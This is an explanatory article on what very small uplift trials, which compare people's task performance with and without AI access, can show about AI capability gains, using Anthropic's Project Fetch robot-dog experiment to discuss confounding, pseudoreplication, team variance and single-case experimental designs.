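# What very small uplift trials can credibly show about AI capability gains

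## Uplift trials and why some are very small

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without access to an AI system. Uplift is the improvement in their performance that the access causes, relative to a stated comparison, most often internet access alone. These are randomised controlled trials, a method developed in medicine to test treatments, and researchers have used them to study AI in fields as varied as teaching, legal work, programming and biology. Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI access, that the UK's AI Security Institute links it to people who intend harm, and that OpenAI has applied it to differences between model versions, with no human performance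 involved. The word also implies an improvement, but access to AI sometimes leaves people no better off.

Much of the interest in these trials comes from safety policy. The companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, the levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards or a new risk assessment. An uplift trial can help show whether a model has reached a threshold.

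### A trial step by step

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them the same five laboratory tasks to attempt alone over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 77 could use the internet and the current models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, on laptops that blocked AI tools. The main outcome, which the researchers registered before the trial began, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. An independent statistician assigned people to the groups at random. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from, but the participants knew which group they were in.

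To measure uplift, we need to know how the 77 people with AI would have done without it. That outcome, called the counterfactual, can't be observed, so the internet-only group stands in for it. Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If participants had chosen their own group, the more confident or more technical among them might have chosen AI and done better for reasons unrelated to it. Random assignment leaves such differences to chance. They tend to even out as groups grow, but in a group of three or four they may not even out at all.

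A trial's result also depends on what it compares. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon with three groups. One group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second, another had the model from the start, and a third never had it. The study therefore measures separately how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch and how much it helps them improve an existing one. Both measurements compare the model with public tools, such as a search engine. The uplift from a new model would probably be smaller if the comparison group already used last year's chatbot.

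Hong and colleagues assigned individuals to conditions, but other researchers assign whole teams, tasks or periods of time. Whatever a trial assigns is its unit of assignment. The number of units matters more than the number of people. Members of a team share plans and mistakes, so two teams of four provide two independent chances for luck to even out, not eight. Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to choose the unit based on how people influence one another. For example, if teammates would share what they learned from the AI, the whole team should be in one condition. Gupta and colleagues summarise an earlier RAND trial that randomised 15 whole teams and found no significant difference between those with AI and those without.

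### Chance, and how statistics allows for it

People differ in skill and patience, and they have good and bad weeks. Teams differ too. A team effect is how much better or worse a team would do than the average team under the same condition. So two groups will almost never score the same, even if AI makes no difference. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

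A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI had no effect. In the researchers' test, "extreme" meant favourable to AI, and the p-value was 0.759. This means that if AI had no effect, the AI group would still do at least this well about three times in four. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, though Kelly and colleagues want a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. A high p-value means the data give little reason to think AI has an effect, but it does not show that AI has none, because the data may be too limited to reveal one.

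A confidence interval is more informative here. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of trials, so the interval is roughly the range of effects compatible with the data. That range includes AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and AI more than doubling it.

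The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. If those rates were right, about 75 people per condition would give the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference, which is called its power. Far fewer people succeeded than planned, so the power was lower. Hong and colleagues later estimated it at about 36% for an AI that doubles the odds of success and 73% for one that triples them. The largest public trial of its kind would thus have missed a doubling of the odds about two times in three. With six people per condition, even the planned rates would yield on average about one success without AI and between two and three with it.

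One remedy is to score progress on a finer scale than success or failure. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22. This pattern is suggestive, and a yes-or-no outcome would have hidden it. But the 21 results are far from independent, because the same people take every step and anyone who stops at an early step is missing from all the later counts.

### Three questions to keep apart

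A trial's internal validity is the extent to which it can show that AI caused the difference it found. Anything besides AI that differs between the conditions threatens it. In the April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model), Anthropic compared several groups of biologists who each had 16 hours for a written task. Some groups could spread those hours over three days and others over four. The extra day may have mattered little, but a comparison between a three-day group and a four-day group cannot separate its effect from the effect of the model.

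A trial can show clearly that AI helped without showing whether it helped a little or a lot. The width of the confidence interval and the choice of measure matter more than the p-value for judging the size of the effect. For example, a higher score on a written plan doesn't show that someone is better able to carry it out. Construct validity is how well the things a trial measures and manipulates correspond to the things people want to know about.

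External validity is whether the effect would appear with other people and other tasks, and a large sample alone does not secure it. A trial with a thousand students may estimate the effect precisely but tell a reader little about experienced professionals. An experiment on a single team might give good evidence that AI caused that team's gains, yet leave almost entirely open whether another team would see them. Small trials are where it happens most often that one of the three questions is answered convincingly and the others are not, and readers can easily mistake that one answer for an answer to all three.

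### What people who run these trials report

Most of what outsiders know about how uplift studies are run comes from *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 16 people who had experience running them. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised controlled trials. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants, the largest had nearly 5,000, and the median was 110. Trials with participants in the low hundreds are evidently feasible, and RAND has since run one on computer security with 157 participants (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The trials that developers run before a release are probably smaller than the median suggests, because the 16 studies included work on education and employment, and only one of the people interviewed worked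 for an AI company.

Several difficulties the interviewees described have no close parallel in medicine. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, whereas a provider can update a model halfway through without telling anyone. If the update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between conditions may still be valid, but it applies to a changing system rather than a particular model. If it reaches only some of them, people in the same condition no longer receive the same treatment. Hong and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when two new models came out during the trial and they gave the AI group access to both.

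The "without AI" baseline also changes from year to year, because search engines now include AI features and free models keep improving. This availability also makes it hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that patients who do not receive a trial drug can seldom get hold of it, while anyone on the internet can find a chatbot. When comparison participants use AI, the two conditions become more alike, which tends to hide an effect. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 internet-only participants admitted to occasional use of AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. One such participant would matter more in a comparison group of six, where they would supply a sixth of the data.

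Skill in using AI also varies between people and grows with practice. An interviewee from an AI company thought that a complete beginner might show little uplift today but a good deal after six months of learning. A large trial averages over such differences, but the result of a small one may depend on which condition the one skilled prompter was assigned to.

### Why some trials have so few participants

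The most obvious reason some uplift trials are very small is that suitable participants are scarce. When a threshold concerns what AI adds to the work of trained specialists, the participants have to be trained specialists, and few of them have two days to spare. Anthropic's trial in the Claude Mythos Preview system card had 12 biologists with doctoral-level training using the new model, 10 using its predecessor and 6 with the internet only. Some groups, especially real attackers, can't be recruited at all, so researchers have to use substitutes. Even ordinary professionals may be too expensive. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had studied legal work with law students because lawyers' time cost too much.

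Secrecy further limits who can take part. A developer testing an unreleased model with its safeguards off, on a task whose details could help an attacker, can admit only people it trusts with both the model and the task. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from pooling results from small trials, because some results may never be published and others lack the details needed to compare them. Of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, the researchers expected never to publish three. One interviewee complained that developers often do not report whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

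Task length is another reason some trials are small. The capabilities that worry people involve weeks or months of work, and a one-hour exercise is a poor proxy for them. Hong and colleagues' participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, or more than 22,000 hours across the trial.

Sources differ on how much of an obstacle money is. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) published an account by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. He puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million but argues that this was not the main obstacle, since some leading biology benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions for models) cost similar amounts. In his account, the scarcer resource was a capable team of four people for over a year. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a "cost cliff" between benchmarks and trials with human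 participants. The two accounts can both be right, because a benchmark may cost as much to build as a trial, but a developer can rerun it on the next model for a fraction of the price, while a trial needs new participants each time. SecureBio expects that researchers might repeat a full trial every year but not for every model.

Time may be the hardest constraint. According to METR, companies typically have days or a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release, and four leading models came out while the eight-week trial was running. The findings also date quickly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the transcripts and found that the models of mid-2025 had often given participants wrong advice; by 2026 newer models were more accurate. A developer may reasonably prefer a small trial now to a large one that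 finishes after it has replaced the model. It may also choose to run no trial. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk.

Researchers disagree about whether very small trials are worth running. SecureBio calls an experiment with ten friends and a rented laboratory "hardly better than anecdata", and warns that people may read a null result as proof of safety even when the trial could not have detected the danger. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a trial should describe how AI changes what people do rather than aim at a single yes-or-no test. The disagreement matters because developers still run such trials. The biology exercise that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.1 had five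 teams, all with access to the model. In an earlier experiment, two teams of Anthropic employees programmed a robot dog, one with AI and one without.

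## One team with AI, one without

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the smallest possible comparison between groups, with one team in each condition. On one day in August 2025, eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, tried to get robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly assigned four of them to a team that worked with Claude, its AI model, and the other four to a team that had internet access but not Claude.

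The work had three stages. In the first, the teams steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller to get a feel for it, and Anthropic expected no uplift. In the second, they had to connect their own computers to the robot, read data from its camera and its lidar (a laser sensor that maps the surroundings), and write a program to drive it, which they then had to use to bring back the ball. In the third, the robot had to find and fetch the ball without a human driver. Anthropic wanted the tasks to fill a day, since it could hardly keep colleagues from their work for longer, and to be easy enough that at least one team could finish them.

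### The day and its results

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the team without it completed six. Neither got the robot to fetch the ball by itself, though the team with Claude wrote a program that detected the ball. The teams differed more in speed. *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that the four programming tasks both teams finished took a total of 181 minutes with Claude and 361 without. Anthropic concluded that the experiment had "demonstrated substantial AI uplift in robotics".

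That whole gap came from connecting to the robot's camera and lidar. There are several ways to connect, and some of the information online is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method too early and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually felt sorry for the team and gave it a hint. Once the camera worked, one person stayed on the lidar while the others moved on, and got it connected only near the end of the day.

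Once it had a camera connection, the team without Claude was faster at the other two tasks, writing a program to drive the robot and working out how to track the robot's position. The team with Claude had nearly solved the tracking problem after about the same amount of time, but its coordinates were flipped. Instead of correcting them, it switched to another member's approach, failed, and returned to fix the original. The team with Claude also wrote about nine times as much code over the day, some of it for side projects. Its driving program took longer to write but was better, because it showed live video from the robot while the other team had to steer by occasional still images.

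The hint helped the team without Claude and so probably narrowed the gap between the teams, while the shared room had the opposite effect. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. The people at that table had been struggling to connect while their rivals' robot was already walking, and their morale did not fully recover.

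The choice of participants matters more, because all eight use Claude every day. Those who lost it said that felt strange, and some thought their coding skills had become less sharp. The gap between the teams therefore reflects both the benefit of having Claude and the difficulty of suddenly losing it. Anthropic expects a smaller gap among people less used to AI, since those given the tool would need time to learn it and the others would not miss it. It also acknowledges that two teams are an "obviously small sample size", that the experiment lasted one day, and that the tasks were "practically trivial".

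### Team and AI arrive together

Suppose all these features had been harmless. The comparison would still have a problem, which is easiest to see when we write out what the observed difference consists of:

observed difference = AI effect + (team effect A − team effect B) + noise

Team A has Claude and team B does not. The experiment measures the difference between their results, but it can't show how much of that difference comes from Claude, from the teams' abilities, or from luck on a particular task, such as which web page someone happens to open first. If team A works twice as fast, Claude could have doubled its speed while the teams were equally good. Claude could also have done nothing because team A was already twice as fast, or it could have made team A four times faster when that team would otherwise have been half as fast as team B. Statisticians call this confounding, because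 the team and the condition change together and nobody can tell their effects apart.

The failed connection is one example. If most teams without Claude would have believed the false claim, avoiding that mistake is part of Claude's contribution. If this team was unlucky or careless, the lost hours are part of the team effect or noise. Anthropic's observers saw the other team work through the connection methods more efficiently with Claude's help, which makes the first explanation more plausible, but they watched only one team do it.

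Random assignment does not separate the effect of AI from the effect of team members' skill, because the best programmer of the eight still ends up on one team or the other. It also does not make the eight people independent units, because the four in each condition then worked together.

*Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* describes individually randomised group treatment trials, which assign people at random and then treat them in groups, where interaction can make members' outcomes alike. *Accounting for Context in Randomized Trials after Assignment* considers the case where everyone in a condition works in a single group. Researchers then can't measure how much results vary from group to group, so they can't judge whether the difference between conditions is larger than that variation.

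*Consort 2010 statement* (Campbell, Piaggio and colleagues, 2012) sets out reporting rules for cluster trials, which assign whole groups such as clinics or schools to conditions. By a standard formula, a cluster trial with m people in each group needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people as a trial that randomises individuals who work alone, where ρ is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. In medical trials ρ is often below 0.05, so using groups of four only slightly increases the number of people needed. In Project Fetch, all members of a team share one outcome, whether the robot finds the ball, so ρ is 1 and the formula gives 4. The eight participants therefore provide only as much information as two people working alone.

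### More data from the same two teams

Taking more measurements of the same two teams would not change the difference between the team effects. If Anthropic had set forty tasks instead of eight, or timed every step, the results would have been less noisy, because luck on particular tasks tends to even out.

Hurlbert (1984) named this mistake in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. Pseudoreplication is testing for a treatment's effect as if many measurements were independent units, when the researcher treated only one unit or a few connected ones. Hurlbert examined 176 field experiments and found it in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests. The paper opens with a 1930 remark by the statisticians Fisher and Wishart that nobody would any longer dream of testing a treatment by comparing one treated plot with one untreated plot.

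One of Hurlbert's examples shows how extra measurements can make false positives more likely. A researcher sprays half of a field with a herbicide that has no effect on the beetles living there, and leaves the other half alone. The halves already differ slightly, with 52 beetles per square metre in one and 50 in the other. With three samples from each half, a standard test gives a false positive about 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. With 30 samples from each half the rate is 16%, and it approaches 100% as more samples are added, because the test is detecting the real difference that existed before spraying. If the researcher instead sprays a random selection of many small plots, the rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

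Two teams also differ before one of them gets an AI. Timing forty tasks might make us very sure that the team with Claude was faster, without making us any surer that Claude was the reason.

The transcript results have the same limit. Anthropic recorded both teams and had Claude write a program to count words that express emotion or confusion. The team without Claude expressed confusion at twice the rate and asked 44% more questions. The difference in net emotion (positive words minus negative ones) was "not statistically significant". With one team per condition, a significance test has to treat words or stretches of talk as its units. Whatever the result, it describes how these eight people talked that day and can't be generalized to other teams with and without Claude.

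Checking that the teams started out equal would not help much either. The controller stage, in which Anthropic expected no uplift, is a poor check because steering a robot by hand is a different skill from programming one. Hurlbert also objects that two units may look alike at the start only because the check was too small to reveal their differences, and that they can diverge later for reasons unrelated to the treatment. He calls chance events that affect an experiment in progress "nondemonic intrusion", and a runaway robot is a fairly clear example.

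In medical statistics, Campbell and colleagues advise against trials with one cluster per condition because no valid analysis of them exists, and they cite a recommended minimum of four. Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023), in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, applied this rule to a Thai trial of a depression treatment that had one hospital in each condition and 41 patients in each hospital. A test needs degrees of freedom, the independent pieces of information left for estimating chance variation. With two conditions, the degrees of freedom equal the total number of clusters minus two, so this trial had none, and its 82 patients do not change that. A randomisation test does not solve the problem either. There are only two ways to give one of two teams the AI, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.5.

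The results of such a trial can look very convincing even though the effect of the treatment can't be separated from differences between the groups. Keller, Deemer and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake*, criticised a Chinese study of 102 women on four college campuses. Three campuses each trained with a different load, and the fourth did no training. The average change in body fat rose with the load, as one would expect if heavier loads worked better, from 1.26 points at the lightest to 3.90 at the heaviest, against 0.97 without training. But because each load was used on only one campus, the campuses themselves could equally explain the differences, and Keller and colleagues called for a correction or a retraction.

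Jamshidi-Naeini and colleagues want studies like the Thai one relabelled "quasi-experimental" and their results read as associations. That seems a little harsh for Project Fetch, where a random draw decided who had Claude. But the practical consequence is much the same, because the twofold difference is a fair estimate with an unknown margin of error.

Schank and Koehnle complain in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem* that few methodological doctrines have had as much influence as pseudoreplication with so little critical analysis. Hurlbert's own position is milder than the way people often use it. In a later reply to another critic, he pointed out that some kinds of experiment without replicated treatments can be validly tested, and designs that switch a single team between conditions many times are an attempt at such an experiment. In the 1984 paper, he also accepts that an unreplicated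 experiment may be the best option when replication costs too much or when the researcher expects a very large effect. He objects to adding a significance test to such an experiment, which gives it an "unmerited veneer of rigor", and would rather people judged the result by common sense and knowledge of the subject.

### How much do teams differ?

To interpret a twofold difference between one team with AI and one without, it helps to estimate how often two teams would differ that much if both or neither had the AI.

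Completion times are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where ratios become differences and doubling a time is as large a change as halving it. The observed twofold gap is then ln 2, or about 0.69. Let σ be the standard deviation of log completion times among teams under the same condition, which includes both team effects and noise. The difference between two such teams' log times has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, because both times vary.

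If σ is 0.2, a team one standard deviation slower than typical takes about 1.2 times as long. The difference between two teams then has a standard deviation of 0.28, and the observed gap is about 2.4 times that. Luck alone would rarely put the team with AI so far ahead. If σ is 0.5, the slower team takes about 1.6 times as long, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.71, and the observed gap is about one standard deviation, which luck alone could easily produce. The value of σ has to come from outside Project Fetch, because estimating it requires at least two teams in the same condition.

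Escape rooms are a reasonable place to look because they give small teams unfamiliar problems with many dead ends, and their operators time the teams.

- Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Incentives in Non-Routine Analytical Team Tasks*, observed 238 teams of paying customers who received no bonus for speed. About 10% finished within 45 minutes and 67% within 60. If log times follow a bell curve, these two figures imply a σ of about 0.17.
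- Schei, Egeland and Andvik (2020), in *Let's Get Out of Here!*, assigned students at random to 81 teams, most of them of four people, as in Project Fetch. In an hour the teams opened 7.88 locks on average, with a standard deviation of 2.65. That corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.33, although locks opened are only a stand-in for speed.
- *Empowering Database Learning Through Remote Educational Escape Rooms* (2024) covers 185 student entries, some of them pairs and some single students. For individual puzzles the figures imply a σ between about 0.4 and 0.5. For the total time it is only about 0.2, partly because good and bad luck on different puzzles cancel out and partly because the total includes only the 89 entries that finished before time ran out.

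For Project Fetch, σ values between 0.3 and 0.5 seem more realistic than 0.2, even though its 181 and 361 minutes are totals over four tasks, which might suggest a low σ. The gap between the two totals came entirely from connecting to the robot, where a team lost hours to one wrong decision. In that respect the day resembles a single hard puzzle.

| σ | Gap in standard deviations | Probability of such a lead by luck | Speed-ups compatible with the result (95%) |
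|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.7% | 1.1 to 3.5 times |
| 0.33 | 1.5 | 7% | 0.8 to 5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 16% | 0.5 to 8 times |

The last column shows the range of true AI effects consistent with a twofold gap for each σ. In the bottom row, it runs from Claude halving a team's speed to Claude making it eight times faster. These figures depend on data from escape rooms, not programming. Studies of software development offer some guidance but no better number. Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus (2009), in *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, had four companies build the same system from the same specification and found that costs varied more than completion times. They also cite a study in which student programmers' times for the same task differed by a factor of about ten. Times for teams of four should vary less than times for individuals, unless everyone has to wait for one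 person to get the connection working.

A technology's real benefit can easily be no larger than the natural variation between similar projects, so Anda and colleagues go too far when they argue that a technology with an apparent effect that small is unlikely to be beneficial. But they are right to compare the effect with that variation. By that standard, Project Fetch gives some reason to believe that Claude helped, but little evidence of how much. The gap between the two teams can fairly be called substantial, but two teams are too few to show that the uplift from Claude was substantial.

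### When the effect is enormous

The arithmetic supports the argument that large effects don't need large samples, which is also the basis of Hurlbert's exception for very large effects. For a gap to reach three standard deviations, one team must be about 2.3 times as fast as the other if σ is 0.2, and about 8 times as fast if σ is 0.5. At any of the σ values above, luck in the choice of teams is not a serious explanation for a difference of more than about tenfold.

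Anthropic's June 2026 follow-up is such a case. Ilie and colleagues gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, and ran the trial three times. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the opening prompt, and approved the model's commands and its moves from one task to the next. The model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds for the four tasks that both human teams had finished. That is 37.7 times faster than the team without Claude and 18.9 times faster than the team with it.

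The larger figure, 38 times, could be due to chance only if an ordinary team without AI could do in under ten minutes what took this one six hours. The other human team, which had help from an earlier Claude, still needed three hours. The model's runs varied little, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the one human team. Even if σ is 0.5, the gap is about seven standard deviations. The same σ gives a range from about 14 to 100 times faster, so a reader can be confident that the model is much faster than such teams, but 38 times is only a rough estimate.

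Chance has been ruled out, but the model may have had help. The human teams had struggled to choose among ways of connecting, and a researcher may have made part of that choice for the model by plugging in the laptop. But this can't be the main explanation for the model's speed, because it was at least ten times faster on every task that either human team had completed, including those that came after the connection.

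The result is strong evidence of what Opus 4.7 can do alone, but it doesn't measure uplift, because nobody in the follow-up attempted the tasks with the new model. The three runs show how consistently the model performs, but not how a team would use it. In the first experiment, people with an AI were sometimes slower than people without one because they pursued several approaches at once or abandoned a nearly correct solution.

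The model's solo time arguably limits how long its users need to take on tasks it can finish. If it can do a job in ten minutes, anyone with access can hand the job over and wait, provided they know that delegation will work and can set it up as well as Anthropic's researcher did. Opus 4.7 could not finish every task. It got the robot behind the ball but could not control it well enough to bring the ball back. The human teams had also failed to program the robot to do this, though a researcher with more robotics experience succeeded. The follow-up did not test uplift, meaning how much faster that researcher, or a beginner, would get there with Opus 4.7.

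The solo results also can't confirm the twofold estimate from 2025, which concerned an older model, Claude Opus 4.1. Before that experiment, Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.1 could do the tasks by itself and found that it got stuck on connecting to the robot, much as the team without Claude later did. The team with Claude managed to connect. This fits the idea that people and the model achieved more together than either could alone, but the experiment had only one team with Claude and one without.

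## Single-case experiments: repeated measurement and replicated effects

If one team has AI and another does not, the teams differ in ability as well as in access. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying the same team in both conditions. When a team works first without AI and then with it, the change in its results consists of:

observed change = AI effect + change over time + noise

The team effect cancels out because it is the same before and after, but anything else that changed in the meantime can still affect the comparison. The team may have got used to the tasks, an absent member may have come back, or the later tasks may have been easier.

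Single-case experiments are designed to separate the effect of an intervention from other changes. The case can be one person, or a group that the researcher treats as a unit, such as a classroom or a team. Psychologists and special education researchers use these designs largely because they have few people to study. Harris, Stevenson and Kauffman (2019), in *Negative Effects of Minimum Requirements for Data Points in Multiple Baseline Designs*, point out that 9 of the 13 categories of special education in the United States each cover less than 1% of schoolchildren, which often makes a group trial impractical. Uplift researchers who need trained specialists face a similar shortage of participants.

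### How a case serves as its own comparison

The researcher begins by measuring the case several times without the intervention to establish a baseline. Suppose a team does a similar task every week and takes between 190 and 210 minutes in each of the first six weeks. If nothing changed, we would expect about 200 minutes in week seven. The researcher gives the team AI that week, and its time falls to about 120 minutes and stays there, well below the baseline prediction.

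This is an AB design, where A is the baseline and B is the intervention phase. Slocum, Pinkelman and colleagues (2022), in *Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple-Baseline Design Variations*, call a single change of this sort only a "potential treatment effect", because something else may have happened in week seven. They group the rival explanations by what each depends on. Maturation builds up as days pass, for example as team members learn to work together. Practice and testing effects build up with the number of sessions. Coincidental events, such as the release of a better search engine, happen on particular dates.

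Repeating the change makes all of these explanations less plausible. If performance improves after 5 baseline sessions in one case, after 10 in another and after 15 in a third, practice could explain the results only if it took effect after a different number of sessions each time, just as the intervention began. Coincidental events would also have to match the start of the intervention in all three cases.

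*Single-Case Designs Technical Documentation* (Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2010) lists further threats, several of which apply to teams. If a researcher gives a team AI because the team has just had a terrible week, the team will probably do better the next week anyway. A run of baseline measurements shows whether the bad week was unusual. Scorers may become stricter or more lenient over time. If a member leaves just as the AI is introduced, the later measurements come from a slightly different team than the baseline did.

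### Withdrawing the intervention

The most direct way to repeat a change is an ABAB design, in which the researcher measures a baseline, introduces the intervention, withdraws it and introduces it again. This gives three chances to demonstrate an effect, one at each change of phase. An event that happened to coincide with the first phase change is unlikely to reverse at the second and return at the third. Steady improvement through practice would not produce a drop when the intervention stops.

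*Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* (Tanious and Onghena, 2019) describes an experiment with a 35-year-old woman who had memory loss and agitation after a brain injury. She received standard occupational therapy in the A phases and a newer form in the B phases. Therapists scored her performance on everyday tasks each day, six times per phase. Her average score was 30% with standard therapy, 64% with the newer form, 54% when she returned to standard therapy and 86% when the newer form resumed.

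Each change went in the expected direction, but her score in the second baseline was much closer to her score under the new therapy than to her score in the first baseline. She may have kept some of what she learned in the new therapy, or she may have been recovering from the injury anyway. Recovery alone does not easily explain the drop in the third phase, so the experiment is still evidence for the new therapy. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because nobody knows what her score would have been by then without it.

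A withdrawal design therefore needs an outcome that returns to roughly its old level when the intervention stops. Stopping the intervention must also be acceptable, and in medicine it often isn't. For example, a doctor can't remove a pacemaker to see whether the patient's dizziness comes back.

### Staggering the start

A multiple-baseline design avoids withdrawing the intervention by introducing it at different times in several cases, or for several behaviours or settings of one case. Each case has its own AB sequence, which researchers call a tier because they usually stack the graphs. More than half of published single-case studies use this design.

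Tanious and Onghena give the example of five people with eating disorders who received therapy by video. All five recorded their meals for 55 days, and therapy began on day 17 for the first person and on days 19, 22, 27 and 28 for the others. Their average rose from 2.6 meals a day to 4.2. The increase followed the start of therapy in all five, which is hard to explain by the passage of time. But the starts were close together. The last two people began one day apart, so a single event could explain both increases.

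The staggered starts allow two comparisons. The first compares each tier before and after its own change. The second compares different tiers on the same dates, such as when the first person has started therapy and improved while others are still waiting. If the people still waiting improve too, something other than therapy is probably responsible.

Slocum and colleagues argue that the comparison between tiers, which many textbooks treat as the main strength of the design, is weaker than it looks. It can reveal an outside event only if the event reaches several tiers and affects them in similar ways. If one participant falls ill or breaks up with a partner, the others' graphs will not show it. They also cite a paradox that Kazdin and Kopel described in 1975. The researcher has to assume that the intervention affects only the tier that receives it but that outside events affect all tiers,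 and either assumption can fail.

Slocum and colleagues defend nonconcurrent designs, in which cases take part at different times, perhaps months apart. Most methodologists consider these designs clearly inferior because no case is still in baseline when another starts the intervention. Slocum and colleagues reply that long gaps make it less likely that one event explains two changes, and that most of the evidence comes from repeated changes within tiers. Their argument is persuasive for events that affect only one participant. It is less so for AI, where a new model or search feature reaches everyone on the same day, and where cases still in baseline in a concurrent design would help reveal its effect.

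If outside events occur at random and each affects only one tier, the probability that they coincide with every change of condition quickly becomes tiny as the number of changes grows. *Revisiting an Analysis of Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple Baseline Designs* (2022) warns that such events are often not random, because they can follow weekly or school-term patterns. If a researcher always introduces AI on a Monday, for example, a change in performance could be due to the day of the week rather than AI.

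### Alternating conditions and moving targets

An alternating-treatments design switches between conditions quickly, often from one session to the next. The researcher compares all the sessions under one condition with all those under the other, without waiting for a stable pattern in each phase. Slow changes such as practice then affect both conditions about equally. In a study that Tanious and Onghena cite, a patient with narcolepsy took three drugs over 15 days, divided into five blocks of three days. Each drug appeared once in every block, in random order, so no drug could end up with all the early days.

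The design needs an intervention whose effects start and stop quickly. Otherwise carryover, the influence of one condition on the next, contaminates the comparison. It also needs many comparable sessions.

In a changing-criterion design, the researcher sets a target for the outcome and moves it in steps. The first such study of smoking paid a heavy smoker to cut down gradually. If the outcome follows each new target, and especially if it moves back when an earlier target is temporarily restored, coincidence and maturation become poor explanations. At least three changes of target are advisable. The design suits behaviour that people can adjust to a target, so it has little use in uplift research, where a team can't be expected to solve a problem exactly 20% faster on request.

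### N-of-1 trials in medicine

Doctors use a close relative of these designs, the N-of-1 trial, in which one patient switches repeatedly between treatments, usually in random order. *Factors Associated With Trial Completion and Adherence in App-Based N-of-1 Trials* credits a landmark example to Guyatt and colleagues, who compared two treatments in a single patient with uncontrolled asthma. *A methodological review of randomised n-of-1 trials* (Hawksworth, Chatters and colleagues, 2024) found 74 randomised trials from 2011 to 2023. The median trial had six treatment periods of about two weeks each. Most studies ran the same trial on several patients (median nine), and only 12 had a single patient.

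Blinding and washout periods, which many of these trials used, are hard to copy with AI. Researchers used blinding in 77% of the trials, for example by giving a placebo that looked like the drug, so that expectations could not explain the difference. This is hard to do with AI because people know whether they have a chatbot. In 43% of the trials, there was a washout period, typically a week, to let one treatment wear off before the next began.

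In the simulations in *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials* (2019), N-of-1 trials had more power than the other two designs to detect a treatment that worked, even with carryover. But carryover also made false positives more common in trials where patients switch treatments, especially N-of-1 trials. Doctors therefore reserve N-of-1 trials mainly for chronic conditions that stay fairly stable and for treatments whose effects fade.

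### What the What Works Clearinghouse requires

The What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's programme for reviewing education research, publishes the most detailed standards for single-case experiments. It convened the panel that wrote the 2010 documentation and has revised the rules several times since. Version 5.0 of its handbook (What Works Clearinghouse, 2022) rates a study as meeting the standards without reservations, meeting them with reservations, or not meeting them. The table shows the requirements for the highest rating, with those for the middle rating in brackets.

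| Requirement | Kratochwill and colleagues, 2010 | What Works Clearinghouse, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of timing | Researcher decides when the condition changes | Same |
| Chances to demonstrate an effect | At least three, at different times | Same |
| Withdrawal design | Four phases, five measurements in each (three) | Four phases, six measurements in the first baseline and five in each later phase (three in each) |
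| Multiple baseline | Six phases, five measurements in each (three) | Six phases with three different start times, six measurements in each baseline and five in each later phase (three in each) |
| Alternating treatments | Five repetitions of the sequence (four) | Five measurements per condition (four), normally no more than two in a row under one condition |
| Agreement between observers | Second observer for 20% of measurements in each condition | Second observer for 20% of all measurements, with some in every phase |

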